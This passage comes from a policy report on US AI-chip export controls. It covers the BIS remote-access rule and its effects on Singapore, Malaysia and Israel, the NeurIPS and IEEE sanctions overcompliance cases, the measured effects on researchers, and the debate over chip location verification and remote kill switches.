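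Foreign operators may find it hard to get a court to settle these questions. The 2018 export control law exempts BIS from most ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency, although a judge might still hear a claim that BIS had exceeded its powers. BIS also put the rule into force before asking for comments, which it will accept until 19 January 2027. The Remote Access Security Act, if Congress passes it, would give BIS a firmer basis for regulating rentals in future, and elected legislators would have taken responsibility for the policy.

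The rule's origins may also affect how long it lasts. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale see this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. The House vote shows that legislators broadly support restricting remote access, but BIS officials must answer licence applications under a rule that their agency did not write.

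### How Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are affected

Singapore's ministries responded within hours. The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports their statement that they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and looking for ways to give Singapore companies "trusted access" to chips. They added that they did not condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. They did not reject the American claim to regulate chips inside Singapore. However, a small country that depends on trade with the United States has good reasons to negotiate quietly, so their restraint does not mean they think the rule is fair.

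In the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but products shipped there accounted for less than 2 per cent. Singapore's government put the share physically delivered there at under 1 per cent. Many multinational companies pay through a Singapore office for chips that go directly to another country. The difference is therefore not evidence of smuggling, but it does not rule smuggling out, because a dishonest buyer can use the same arrangement. A licence requirement for chips entering Singapore would miss most of the orders billed there, although it would apply to any that went on to Malaysia or the other listed countries.

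The Megaspeed affair, which had led to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, also complicates the American case. BIS now considers a country's cooperation on enforcement when it reviews a licence, but according to Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, Singapore was the one asking for cooperation in this case. Teo said that her government began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and realised only around June that BIS was interested in it too. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Singapore asked for American help to trace Megaspeed's servers, and that the American server maker Supermicro provided very little information. Teo declined to speculate about why US agencies had not helped more.

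The week before BIS acted, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures are useful because regulators can compare them and question a data centre that has imported 10,000 chips but uses only enough power for 2,000. BIS could encourage such measures by stating how much disclosure would get a country removed from the list.

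Israel is not one of the five countries, but a third part of the rule affects its chip designers. BIS has removed some of the ways a factory such as TSMC could rebut the presumption that an advanced processor belongs to the strictest class. A factory needs a licence to ship chips in that class to any destination unless the designer is "approved" or "authorised". Holland & Knight explain that a company can be authorised only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of American partner countries. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli companies will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

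A Taiwanese factory could therefore need American permission to send an AI chip designed by an Israeli start-up to a customer in Germany. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from using foreign subsidiaries to get chips made abroad, which is a serious concern. But the start-up may have no Chinese owners or customers, and it is much less able than a large company to survive months without products while it waits for approval.

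The rule came out just before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and it took effect that day. Chinese officials might see it as an attempt to gain something to trade at the summit, but the scandal at Nvidia is at least as likely to explain the timing. Either way, Singapore and Malaysia will have been burdened by a restriction that Washington did not consider essential if the administration later relaxes the rule in return for an unrelated concession, as it did with its restrictions on the H20.

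### Security and commercial advantage for American operators

The exemption for American-owned recipients in the five countries has a security rationale. US prosecutors can reach the executives of Amazon or Microsoft more easily than those of a private company in Jakarta, and large American companies have a lot to lose from smuggling. Suppliers must also report every exempt transaction to BIS each month, including the type and number of chips and their intended recipients.

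The limit on renting to companies from restricted countries applies to American data centres abroad as well as foreign ones, so Microsoft's site in Malaysia needs a licence to give Tencent more than 12 million TPP. BIS evidently thinks an American company is unlikely to let its chips go missing but might rent them to a customer it shouldn't. This judgement about risk is coherent, and it makes the exemption based on American ownership look less like a simple favour to American business.

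It does not explain why every other nationality is excluded. The Diffusion Rule had also favoured companies from 18 partner countries, including Japan. Under the new rule, a Japanese cloud company building in Thailand needs a licence for each shipment unless another exception applies, while its American competitor does not. Japan has its own export controls and has helped the United States restrict chipmaking tools. If BIS still trusts Japanese companies to run data centres in Japan without a licence, it should explain why it trusts them less than American companies in Thailand.

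The commercial effect could be large. The Straits Times describes a "two-tier" market in Singapore, where local and other foreign operators face strict licensing but Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. Suppose an American and a Singaporean company both bid to provide a bank with 2,000 chips by March. The American company can order them at once, but the Singaporean company can't promise a delivery date because it doesn't know when BIS will answer. It may lose the contract even if BIS would eventually have approved the sale.

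National Law Review also points out that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia does not need one under this rule to rent them in Virginia. American authorities can watch a site in Virginia more closely and shut it down if necessary, but an army that trained a model on the chips would benefit just as much from either site. The rule therefore gives Chinese customers a reason to move their business to the United States, even though it is meant to deny them compute.

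BIS could test its security argument by offering the exemption to any operator that reports monthly, reveals its owners and lets inspectors count its chips. Companies that wanted to smuggle chips would be reluctant to accept those terms, and honest ones could compete with Amazon. The approvals for the United Arab Emirates suggest that officials can judge organisations individually. As long as BIS reserves the exemption for American companies, foreign governments have good reason to see it as partly a commercial preference.

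A university or company that cannot get a licence can still rent from an American-owned data centre. This reduces the harm but leaves it dependent on an operator that Washington controls. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that President Trump has commented on possible restrictions on American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether they will become policy. If they do, customers in Singapore could lose that compute too, and the rule would already have made it harder for other suppliers to serve them.

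## The NeurIPS submission ban and the costs to researchers

Restrictions aimed at armies and companies can also affect scientists, even when no chips are involved. In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, announced that it could not publish work from institutions under US sanctions. It withdrew most of the ban four days later, after finding that the law had never required it.

### What NeurIPS announced and withdrew

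The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) received more than 21,500 papers in 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. AI researchers value acceptance there much as biologists value publication in a leading journal, so exclusion can damage a young scientist's career. The 2026 conference is in Sydney, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris, but the foundation that runs it is based in California and must obey US law wherever the conference is held.

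On 23 March the foundation published a handbook for authors and reviewers, in which it claimed that US law barred it from providing "services", including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. To identify these institutions, the foundation linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions. The tool covers several lists, which include Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and AI companies such as Megvii.

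Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, asked Chinese scientists not to submit or review papers for NeurIPS. It threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology ended travel grants for the conference and stopped accepting NeurIPS 2026 papers as main achievements in applications for project funding, according to its *Statement* (2026). Some researchers outside China joined the protest. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore whom the ban did not affect, refused to review that year.

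NeurIPS apologised later that day, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) said that its link covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It now refuses only people and institutions on OFAC's strictest list, and those it reasonably believes represent or are affiliated with them.

The Chinese association confirmed after the apology that its boycott would continue, according to the Taiwanese news report *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* from 聯合新聞網. It said that scholars could still submit if they paid their own way or found other funding, and that authors could ask a national society to assess a 2026 paper. But a Chinese scientist quoted in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) said that many colleagues would not submit for fear of seeming "politically incorrect". Some of the harm to Chinese researchers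 therefore came from Chinese institutions. The American side could have foreseen that harm, though it did not choose it, as with China's limits on rare earths.

The protesters had considerable influence over the conference. An unsigned analysis, *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), estimates that institutions in mainland China produce 12 to 15 per cent of NeurIPS papers. The Wire China cites another count, in which China ranked ahead of the United States in 2025. NeurIPS also needed more than 20,000 volunteer reviewers that year, many of them probably Chinese. A few dozen scientists at a blocked institution in Iran could not have put the same pressure on the organisers, although they might have had as good a claim to a fair hearing.

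### Blocked persons and the Entity List

The United States keeps several lists of foreign organisations, and they forbid different things.

| List | Agency | What it forbids | Effect on reviewing a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals, or blocked persons | OFAC | Almost all dealings with Americans, who must also freeze the listed party's assets | NeurIPS treats review as forbidden, but no court has decided |
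| Chinese military-industrial companies | OFAC | American investment in their publicly traded securities | None |
| Entity List | BIS | Sending them controlled goods, software or know-how without a licence | None, if the author intends to publish the paper |

SMIC is on the second and third lists. An American company needs a licence to sell controlled tools to SMIC, and an American pension fund may not buy its shares. Neither rule stops an American professor from reviewing a paper by an SMIC engineer.

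The handbook's link combined the first two lists but left out the Entity List, which OFAC does not run. The Taiwanese report, however, named the Entity List as the basis of the ban. A Chinese university on that list could have submitted papers unless OFAC had listed it too. Even so, many Chinese scientists had reason to think their university would be next.

The ban therefore resulted from overcompliance with financial sanctions, not from the chip controls. An organisation overcomplies when it refuses more than the law requires for fear of breaking it. That fear is rational for a conference, which could face penalties for serving one blocked institution but not for turning away 1,000 authors it could lawfully accept. The boycott meant that refusing authors could harm the conference too, and the foundation then found that it could make the ban much narrower.

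Even the corrected policy is carelessly written. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* wrongly places OFAC, a Treasury office, in the State Department, and a later version of the NeurIPS (2026) handbook refers authors to "U.S. State Department Guidelines". The policy also doesn't define "affiliated", so a doctor who works at an ordinary hospital but teaches one day a week at a blocked university cannot tell whether she may submit.

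It is also unclear whether the law requires NeurIPS to refuse papers from blocked institutions. According to The Transmitter, OFAC in 2004 reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. That decision let the engineering society IEEE continue reviewing and copyediting work from Iran and Cuba, but an author in an embargoed country is not necessarily at a blocked institution. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* describes a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted that blocked people could speak at a public conference under narrow conditions. Peer review involves more back-and-forth than a speech, so that precedent does not settle the question either.

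Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, suggested that the organisers disclose whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption. This would require little effort. If OFAC refused, the excluded authors would at least know that the government, rather than a cautious lawyer, had made the decision.

### How IEEE restricted Huawei's reviewers in 2019

IEEE, which is based in New York and publishes many of the leading engineering journals, had made a similar mistake seven years earlier. On 16 May 2019 BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List. Six days later IEEE (2019) told its volunteers what Huawei's employees could still do.

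They could attend conferences, give talks and submit papers, but they could not see or review other people's manuscripts until IEEE had accepted them. Letting them review accepted manuscripts was an empty concession, since the main purpose of peer review is to decide what to accept. The guidance even barred listed parties from ordering an IEEE hat or coffee mug shipped from the United States.

The China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with IEEE's publishing arm, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, announced that she would leave IEEE's editorial boards until it changed course. IEEE's president-elect, Toshio Fukuda, told a Chinese newspaper that the restriction violated the academic community's fundamental values, Sixth Tone reported.

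When IEEE asked the US government what the law required, officials replied that export controls did not apply to its publishing, according to SCMP's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees peer review process*. On 2 June, 11 days after its first statement, IEEE (2019) allowed Huawei's employees to edit and review again. The new guidance distinguished the listed company from its employees. For example, they could now have a mug sent to their homes. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) explained that the society had acted quickly to protect its volunteers from possible "significant penalties".

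COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) reproduces a rule that had for years counted sending a paper to foreign reviewers as publication. IEEE misjudged the rule even though it employed lawyers and published on thousands of technical subjects. A small conference run by volunteers would find it harder to interpret the rule correctly.

IEEE had a stronger legal basis for ending its restriction than NeurIPS did, because the government had assured IEEE that reviewing was lawful, while NeurIPS relied on its own revised reading of the sanctions. NeurIPS could exclude Chinese companies again if OFAC took a stricter view or the foundation hired more cautious lawyers.

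### What the law protects

American export law protects open science. Under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the export regulations do not cover the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists intend to publish and share. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) similarly protects manuscripts, data and algorithms that authors send to co-authors, editors or reviewers intending to publish them. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, this protection applies even if the journal rejects the paper.

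The exclusion covers what the research produces, but not controlled know-how that someone supplies for the research. Suppose a professor in Michigan and a doctoral student from China develop a new training method and publish it. They need no licence to share their results. But if a chipmaker then lends the professor unpublished design files for a controlled processor, showing them to the student may require a licence, even in Michigan. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

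A sponsor can also remove the protection by accident. *Fundamental research exclusion exemption*, guidance from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, explains that a project loses the exclusion if the researchers let a sponsor approve their publications or exclude people by citizenship. A company that insists on checking papers for commercial secrets may therefore bring the project under export control.

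The exclusion covers information but not equipment, which is its most important limit for AI researchers abroad. A scientist in Shanghai may read every NeurIPS paper and publish her own, but nobody may send her an H100 without a licence. She can learn how an experiment works without being able to repeat it. The exclusion therefore only partly satisfies the claim that people have a right to take part in science.

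### What studies have measured

The Wire China reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. She found that the share written jointly by Chinese and American researchers had been falling in recent years, and that their collaboration in AI peaked in 2019. The chip controls began in October 2022, so they cannot have started the decline, though they may have prolonged it. The pandemic, visa refusals and criminal investigations all came before the controls.

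Most of the investigations were part of the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to charges against some academics. Aghion and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, used the Scopus publication database to compare Chinese researchers who had worked with American co-authors with those who had not. After the programme began, the average quality of the first group's papers fell, and these researchers turned away from American partners. The most productive researchers lost the most. This comparison gives better evidence of causation than a simple trend would, but only for the effects of research-security enforcement.

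*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and about 61 per cent had thought of leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The survey closed in March 2022, seven months before the first chip rule, so it cannot measure that rule's effect.

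Pressure on collaboration has continued. On 19 October 2026 the Pentagon announced that certain American universities had fully dealt with their ties to institutions on its "1286 list" of foreign research bodies it considers a security concern. China's commerce ministry complained that such measures force American institutions to take sides (Xinhua, *China urges U.S. to stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*, 2026). An unnamed American computer scientist told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". His university now struggles to attract any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

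Chinese research as a whole has not shrunk. Authors based in China wrote 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, twice their share in 2020. However, serious harm might not show up in a count of papers, because a group that cannot get chips may still publish just as often by choosing problems that need less computing power.

None of this work isolates the effect of the chip controls on academic research, and no published study seems to do so. The New York Fed researchers studied the finances of American suppliers, not research at listed universities. A better study could follow Chinese university groups from before October 2022 and compare those whose work needs many chips with those who work on theory. It would also need a similar comparison in a country without controls, since AI grew more expensive everywhere in those years. Smuggled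 and rented chips would complicate the comparison, because researchers have good reason not to mention them in their papers.

### Price, poverty and export law

University researchers in countries not subject to export controls complain about a shortage of compute. Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five. The sample is too small to give reliable figures for any one country, but it suggests the problem is widespread.

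The same team tested how much academics could do with the computing power they had. Pythia-1B, a small language model, originally took 64 processors three days to train, or 192 processor-days. The researchers estimated that, with better settings, four processors could reproduce it in 18 days, or 72 processor-days. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that would cost about $5,200. An American laboratory could often cover this with a grant, but not the millions needed for a model hundreds of times larger.

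In poorer countries, $5,200 may exceed a research group's yearly budget. Local facilities are also scarce. In 2025, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford found that the large public cloud companies offered AI chips from data centres in only a little over 30 countries. Their method leaves out machines that universities and governments own, so it understates what some countries have. Most of the countries without such a data centre were free to import chips, so export law does not explain the gap.

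Price, poverty and export law can overlap, as some hypothetical researchers illustrate.

| Researcher | What stands in the way | Would ending the controls help? |
|---|---|---|
| A physicist in Ohio with $50,000 for computing | Price | No |
| A doctor in Malawi whose hospital loses power every day | Poverty | No |
| A computer scientist in Shanghai with a grant for 64 H100s | Export law | Yes |
| A lecturer at a poor college in western China | Price and export law | Not without money as well |

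Ending the controls might make matters slightly worse for the physicist, because Chinese companies would compete for the same limited supply and could push up the price. Export law therefore does not explain every shortage in a university. The scientist in Shanghai still has a claim to be taken seriously, even though a doctor in Malawi has other problems, because the United States decided that she could not spend her grant on American chips, whereas it did not cause Malawi's power cuts.

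Outside China, the controls have probably done little harm to academics so far. The AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted most of their orders and never came into operation. The November 2026 rule may cause delays for universities in Singapore and the four other listed countries, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured them.

### The case for restricting universities with military ties

Some universities also do weapons research. China's National University of Defense Technology belongs to the army and designs supercomputers. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2015 because it believed the university's machines were being used for work on nuclear explosives. Several civilian-run universities, such as Beihang in Beijing, also do a lot of defence research. A state that refuses to sell chips to a missile factory has the same reason to refuse them to a university department that designs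 missiles.

The rest of such a university is a harder case. A cluster that linguists use can also simulate the airflow around a warhead, and the army could overrule any promise to keep weapons engineers out. This is a good reason to refuse the whole institution a large shared cluster, even though most of its students and staff have nothing to do with weapons.

The argument is much weaker for peer review. A reviewer from a military university may see a result some months before publication, but this gives the army a small advantage at most, and AI researchers often post their papers online before review anyway. When the university submits a paper, it gives foreigners information about its own work, so refusing to review the paper would leave American officials knowing less about that work.

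Defence ties also vary widely. One university may have a single contract for battlefield medicine, while another may depend on the army for half its budget. BIS could list the departments that do weapons work and the shared computing centres they use, and leave out other departments that can show they have separate equipment. This would take more investigation than listing a whole university, but it would burden fewer people who pose no threat.

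### Remedies for researchers

The easiest remedy would address overcompliance, and it would not give adversaries any more chips. BIS settled the IEEE dispute by explaining what its rules meant, and OFAC could do the same by publishing guidance on whether a conference may review papers from blocked institutions. It could also promise not to penalise organisers who follow the guidance in good faith. Negotiators removed a similar fear from ordinary research when they exempted the reporting of security flaws from the controls on intrusion software.

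BIS could restore the exemption for small orders in countries outside the restricted group, at least for established universities. Extending it to China would be riskier, and how much riskier would depend on the size of the allowance. If 1,000 Chinese universities each bought 64 H100s, the total would be 64,000 chips, with about 3 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI's median estimate implies China had at the end of 2025. That would add little to the country's total, but the government could train a large model if it gathered all the chips in one place. An allowance of eight each would add only 8,000 chips. Eight are plenty for reproducing small models like Pythia-1B, so many scientists could check published work, but they would not be enough for research on the most capable systems.

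Larger projects could apply for a research licence. BIS would approve a university department once, for a set number of chips over several years, and in return the department would record who used them and admit inspectors. The sale of India's first Cray supercomputer suggests that this can work. China's government may be less willing to admit inspectors, which would give BIS a fair reason to refuse a licence. The terms would need careful drafting, because a project could lose its protection as fundamental research if the licence let officials approve papers or exclude researchers by nationality. BIS would also have to answer within a fixed time, because a doctoral student with three years of funding cannot wait a year for a decision.

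Supervised cloud access would avoid sending chips to China. A researcher there would rent time on machines in another country, and the operator would verify her identity, limit how much computing power she could use and cut her off if she broke the terms. The operator could see how many chips she used and for how long, but would find it harder to tell what the calculation was for. Limiting the size of calculations would therefore be a better safeguard than trying to judge each project.

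Researchers would lose some independence under this arrangement. Hospitals are often not allowed to send patients' records abroad, and a scientist may not want a competing company to host her unpublished work. If the United States were the only host, it could end the service in the next trade dispute. A consortium of universities in several countries would be a better operator than a single American cloud company, provided it published its admission rules and let rejected applicants appeal. It could also subsidise computing time for researchers in poorer countries, which would help the doctor in Malawi if she had a working internet connection and enough electricity to use it.

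## Chips that report their location or can be switched off

An American supplier usually cannot track a chip after delivering it to a data centre in Malaysia. This is why BIS now makes a Singapore university apply for a licence before buying even one H100. Some engineers and legislators want a way to check on chips after the sale instead. A government could then allow sales to harmless buyers and act only against those who passed chips on.

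The proposals involve three functions. A chip may report its location, allow someone to switch it off remotely, or limit what its owner can do with it, for example by slowing down once it has done a licensed amount of work. Location reporting gives officials information, while the other two functions give them control over someone else's machine.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification is a technical check that an exported chip is where its licence says it should be. The method closest to being used measures delay, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with its own cryptographic key to prove its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

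Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the equipment along the way adds delays.

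If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shanghai, because Shanghai is about 3,800 km away and a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for these checks, puts the best accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km).

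A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may mean either that the chip has moved or that its owner has a poor connection. Suppose 100,000 chips are abroad and smugglers have taken 500 of them. A check flags all 500, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,500, which is 995 chips. Two-thirds of the alarms therefore concern honest owners. Most owners could put up with a phone call or a visit after an alarm, but an automatic shutdown would disable 995 chips whose owners did nothing wrong.

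### How ready each function is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews published proposals and rates how close each is to use. Ansari did no testing of his own and took the more cautious view where his sources disagreed.

| Function | Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting location | Software that measures delay | Near-term: needs engineering but no fundamental research |
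| Limiting use | A meter on the chip that counts its calculations | Needs research and development |
| Limiting use | A cap on fast connections between chips | Speculative |
| Remote disabling | A chip that slows or stops unless someone renews its licence | Needs research and development; politically speculative |

Engineers have demonstrated location checks based on signal delay on H100s, according to Transformer. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only need to update the chips' built-in software, and that fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world accurately. Ansari cites an earlier estimate of several dozen servers and a total cost over several years of less than $1 million, the price of about 33 H100s at an assumed $30,000 each.

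Limits on use are further away, although the H100 already has counters for its calculations, network traffic and power use. A licence could in principle set a maximum for each. But Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms began in January 2027, it would be widespread enough at some point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

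In the most detailed design for an off-switch, the chip needs a fresh cryptographic licence at regular intervals and stops working when its allowance runs out. Another version would instead slow the chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Both depend on somebody renewing the licence, so an official could disable a foreign data centre by not renewing it. A strike or a computer fault at the licensing office could also disable the data centre.

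### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to write such checks into American law. The version in Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have made BIS require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee nevertheless approved a revised version that month by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

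Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

In June 2026 the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga proposed adding the bill to the annual defence bill. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Secretary would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow a reliable check on whether a chip has gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another that the Secretary names. It could be:

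- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- signals exchanged with a landmark server
- some other method that gives the Secretary significant confidence.

The bill therefore requires only the first of the three functions, not limits on use or remote disabling, and a buyer might meet that requirement without any tracking software. The bill does not prohibit kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety claims that it "explicitly forbids" them. It states only that nothing in the measure may be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing restricts what a chip can do outside a permitted area.) BIS might still try to impose a kill switch as a licence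 condition under its existing powers.

The bill would also let BIS keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user, and require improved mechanisms after a further assessment. That assessment may cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use", which goes beyond locating chips. None of these duties would apply to chips inside the United States.

Some supporters think the bill has become too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise objects that the deadline has been extended from 180 days to a year, and that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than unannounced ones. The June text is also weaker than the March version she quotes, because it says the final rule "may", rather than must, make companies report failed checks.

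The White House opposed the bill in August, according to Semafor, but the scandal at Nvidia gave it new momentum. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the defence bill. Eastland describes a version that would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. As of 4 December, the final text was not public and Congress had not passed it.

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November, without waiting for a law to require it, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips. It sends data from the servers to Nvidia but cannot change anything on them, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia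 has given no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalties. A private company has thus decided which foreign businesses must report to it, and those businesses have few other suppliers.

### Whether precision makes controls more acceptable

Supporters of these checks argue that better information lets a government restrict fewer people. This argument is convincing for countries outside the restricted group. If the Singapore university's 500 H100s reported their location every day, BIS would quickly learn of a diversion and have much less reason to make the university wait for a licence. The same reasoning would have applied to Poland under the AI Diffusion Rule.

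Location checks would do much less for harmless buyers in China. A hospital in Shanghai and a weapons laboratory across the city may be 15 km apart, well within the error of even the best estimate, so a chip could move from one to the other and still pass. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it over the internet. Officials who wanted to sell to the hospital but not to the laboratory would need inspectors, or chips that limit their own use or can be switched off. Those two chip functions are the least ready and give the most control to whoever operates them.

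The checks also don't affect chips built without a reporting function. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Software on Nvidia's products would not have detected those chips.

Even where precision could help, it will do so only if a government uses it to relax other restrictions. Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary would give any recommendations for loosening export rules on chips that carry security mechanisms, but nobody would have to act on them. BIS could impose tracking and keep every licence requirement it has now. The university in Singapore would then wait six months for permission to buy its chips and still have to report their location. Congress could write the bargain that supporters describe into the bill, for example by exempting orders below 1,000 chips from licensing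 if the buyer accepts location checks.

Remote disabling raises a more serious objection because it can stop chips that a hospital already depends on, whereas a sales ban only prevents it from buying more. Suppose a hospital group in Brazil runs its cancer scans on 200 chips, and Brazil and the United States quarrel over tariffs. The group could keep using ordinary chips for years while it looked for another supplier. If the chips were licensed, Washington could halt the scans within days, and Brazil's negotiators would know this even if it never did so.

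Disabling a chip that someone has paid for is much closer to doing harm than refusing to sell them one, because it takes away something they own. A defender could reply that the buyer accepted this condition, as a tenant accepts a lease. That would be a good answer if buyers could choose among many suppliers, but their consent carries little weight if they cannot get a comparable chip without an off-switch.

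Remote off-switches sometimes work as their supporters promise. In 2022 Russian soldiers took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Ukraine and shipped some of it to Chechnya, where it turned out to have been locked remotely. But the same lock would work against a farmer who had bought his tractor honestly, so his safety depends on who can use it and what rules they follow. Ansari regards the main objection to remotely disabling chips as political rather than technical, because an off-switch would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage". If the law allowed the function in chips sold in the United States, an American president or company that controlled the switch could also use it against domestic opponents.

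### China's suspicion of the H20

Some buyers already fear that such switches exist. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "back doors" in the chip, meaning hidden ways in that its owner doesn't know about. The regulator pointed out that American legislators wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and claimed that American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either feature.

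Nvidia denied the allegation that its chips had back doors. The Center for AI Safety quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Chinese officials were soon discouraging companies from buying the H20 anyway. They may have believed the allegation, found it a useful reason to steer customers towards Huawei, or both, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought might be diverted to China. Investigators have long used such devices against smugglers, and a tracker in a crate or a server's casing can't control a chip. Still, a customer who learned of an undisclosed tracker would have reason to doubt other assurances.

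Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed location technology, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The announcement probably made Nvidia's denial harder to believe in Beijing, although it did not contradict it, because customers install the technology, Fleet Intelligence, knowingly and can read the code that runs on their servers. The same article quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's warning that rushed security features risk "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". The association has a commercial interest in opposing the bill, but China's response to the H20 shows that the risk is real.

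### Which safeguard solves which problem

Foreign buyers have several distinct worries about these chips, and each of the usual safeguards deals with a different one.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it does not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Open designs | Functions hidden in the design | Misuse of a function that everyone knows about |
| Shared keys | One government switching chips off alone | Several keyholders acting together |
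| Limits set in law | Officials finding new uses for the system | A later legislature, or secret disobedience |
| Independent inspection | Having to trust the seller's or the buyer's word | Misuse between visits |

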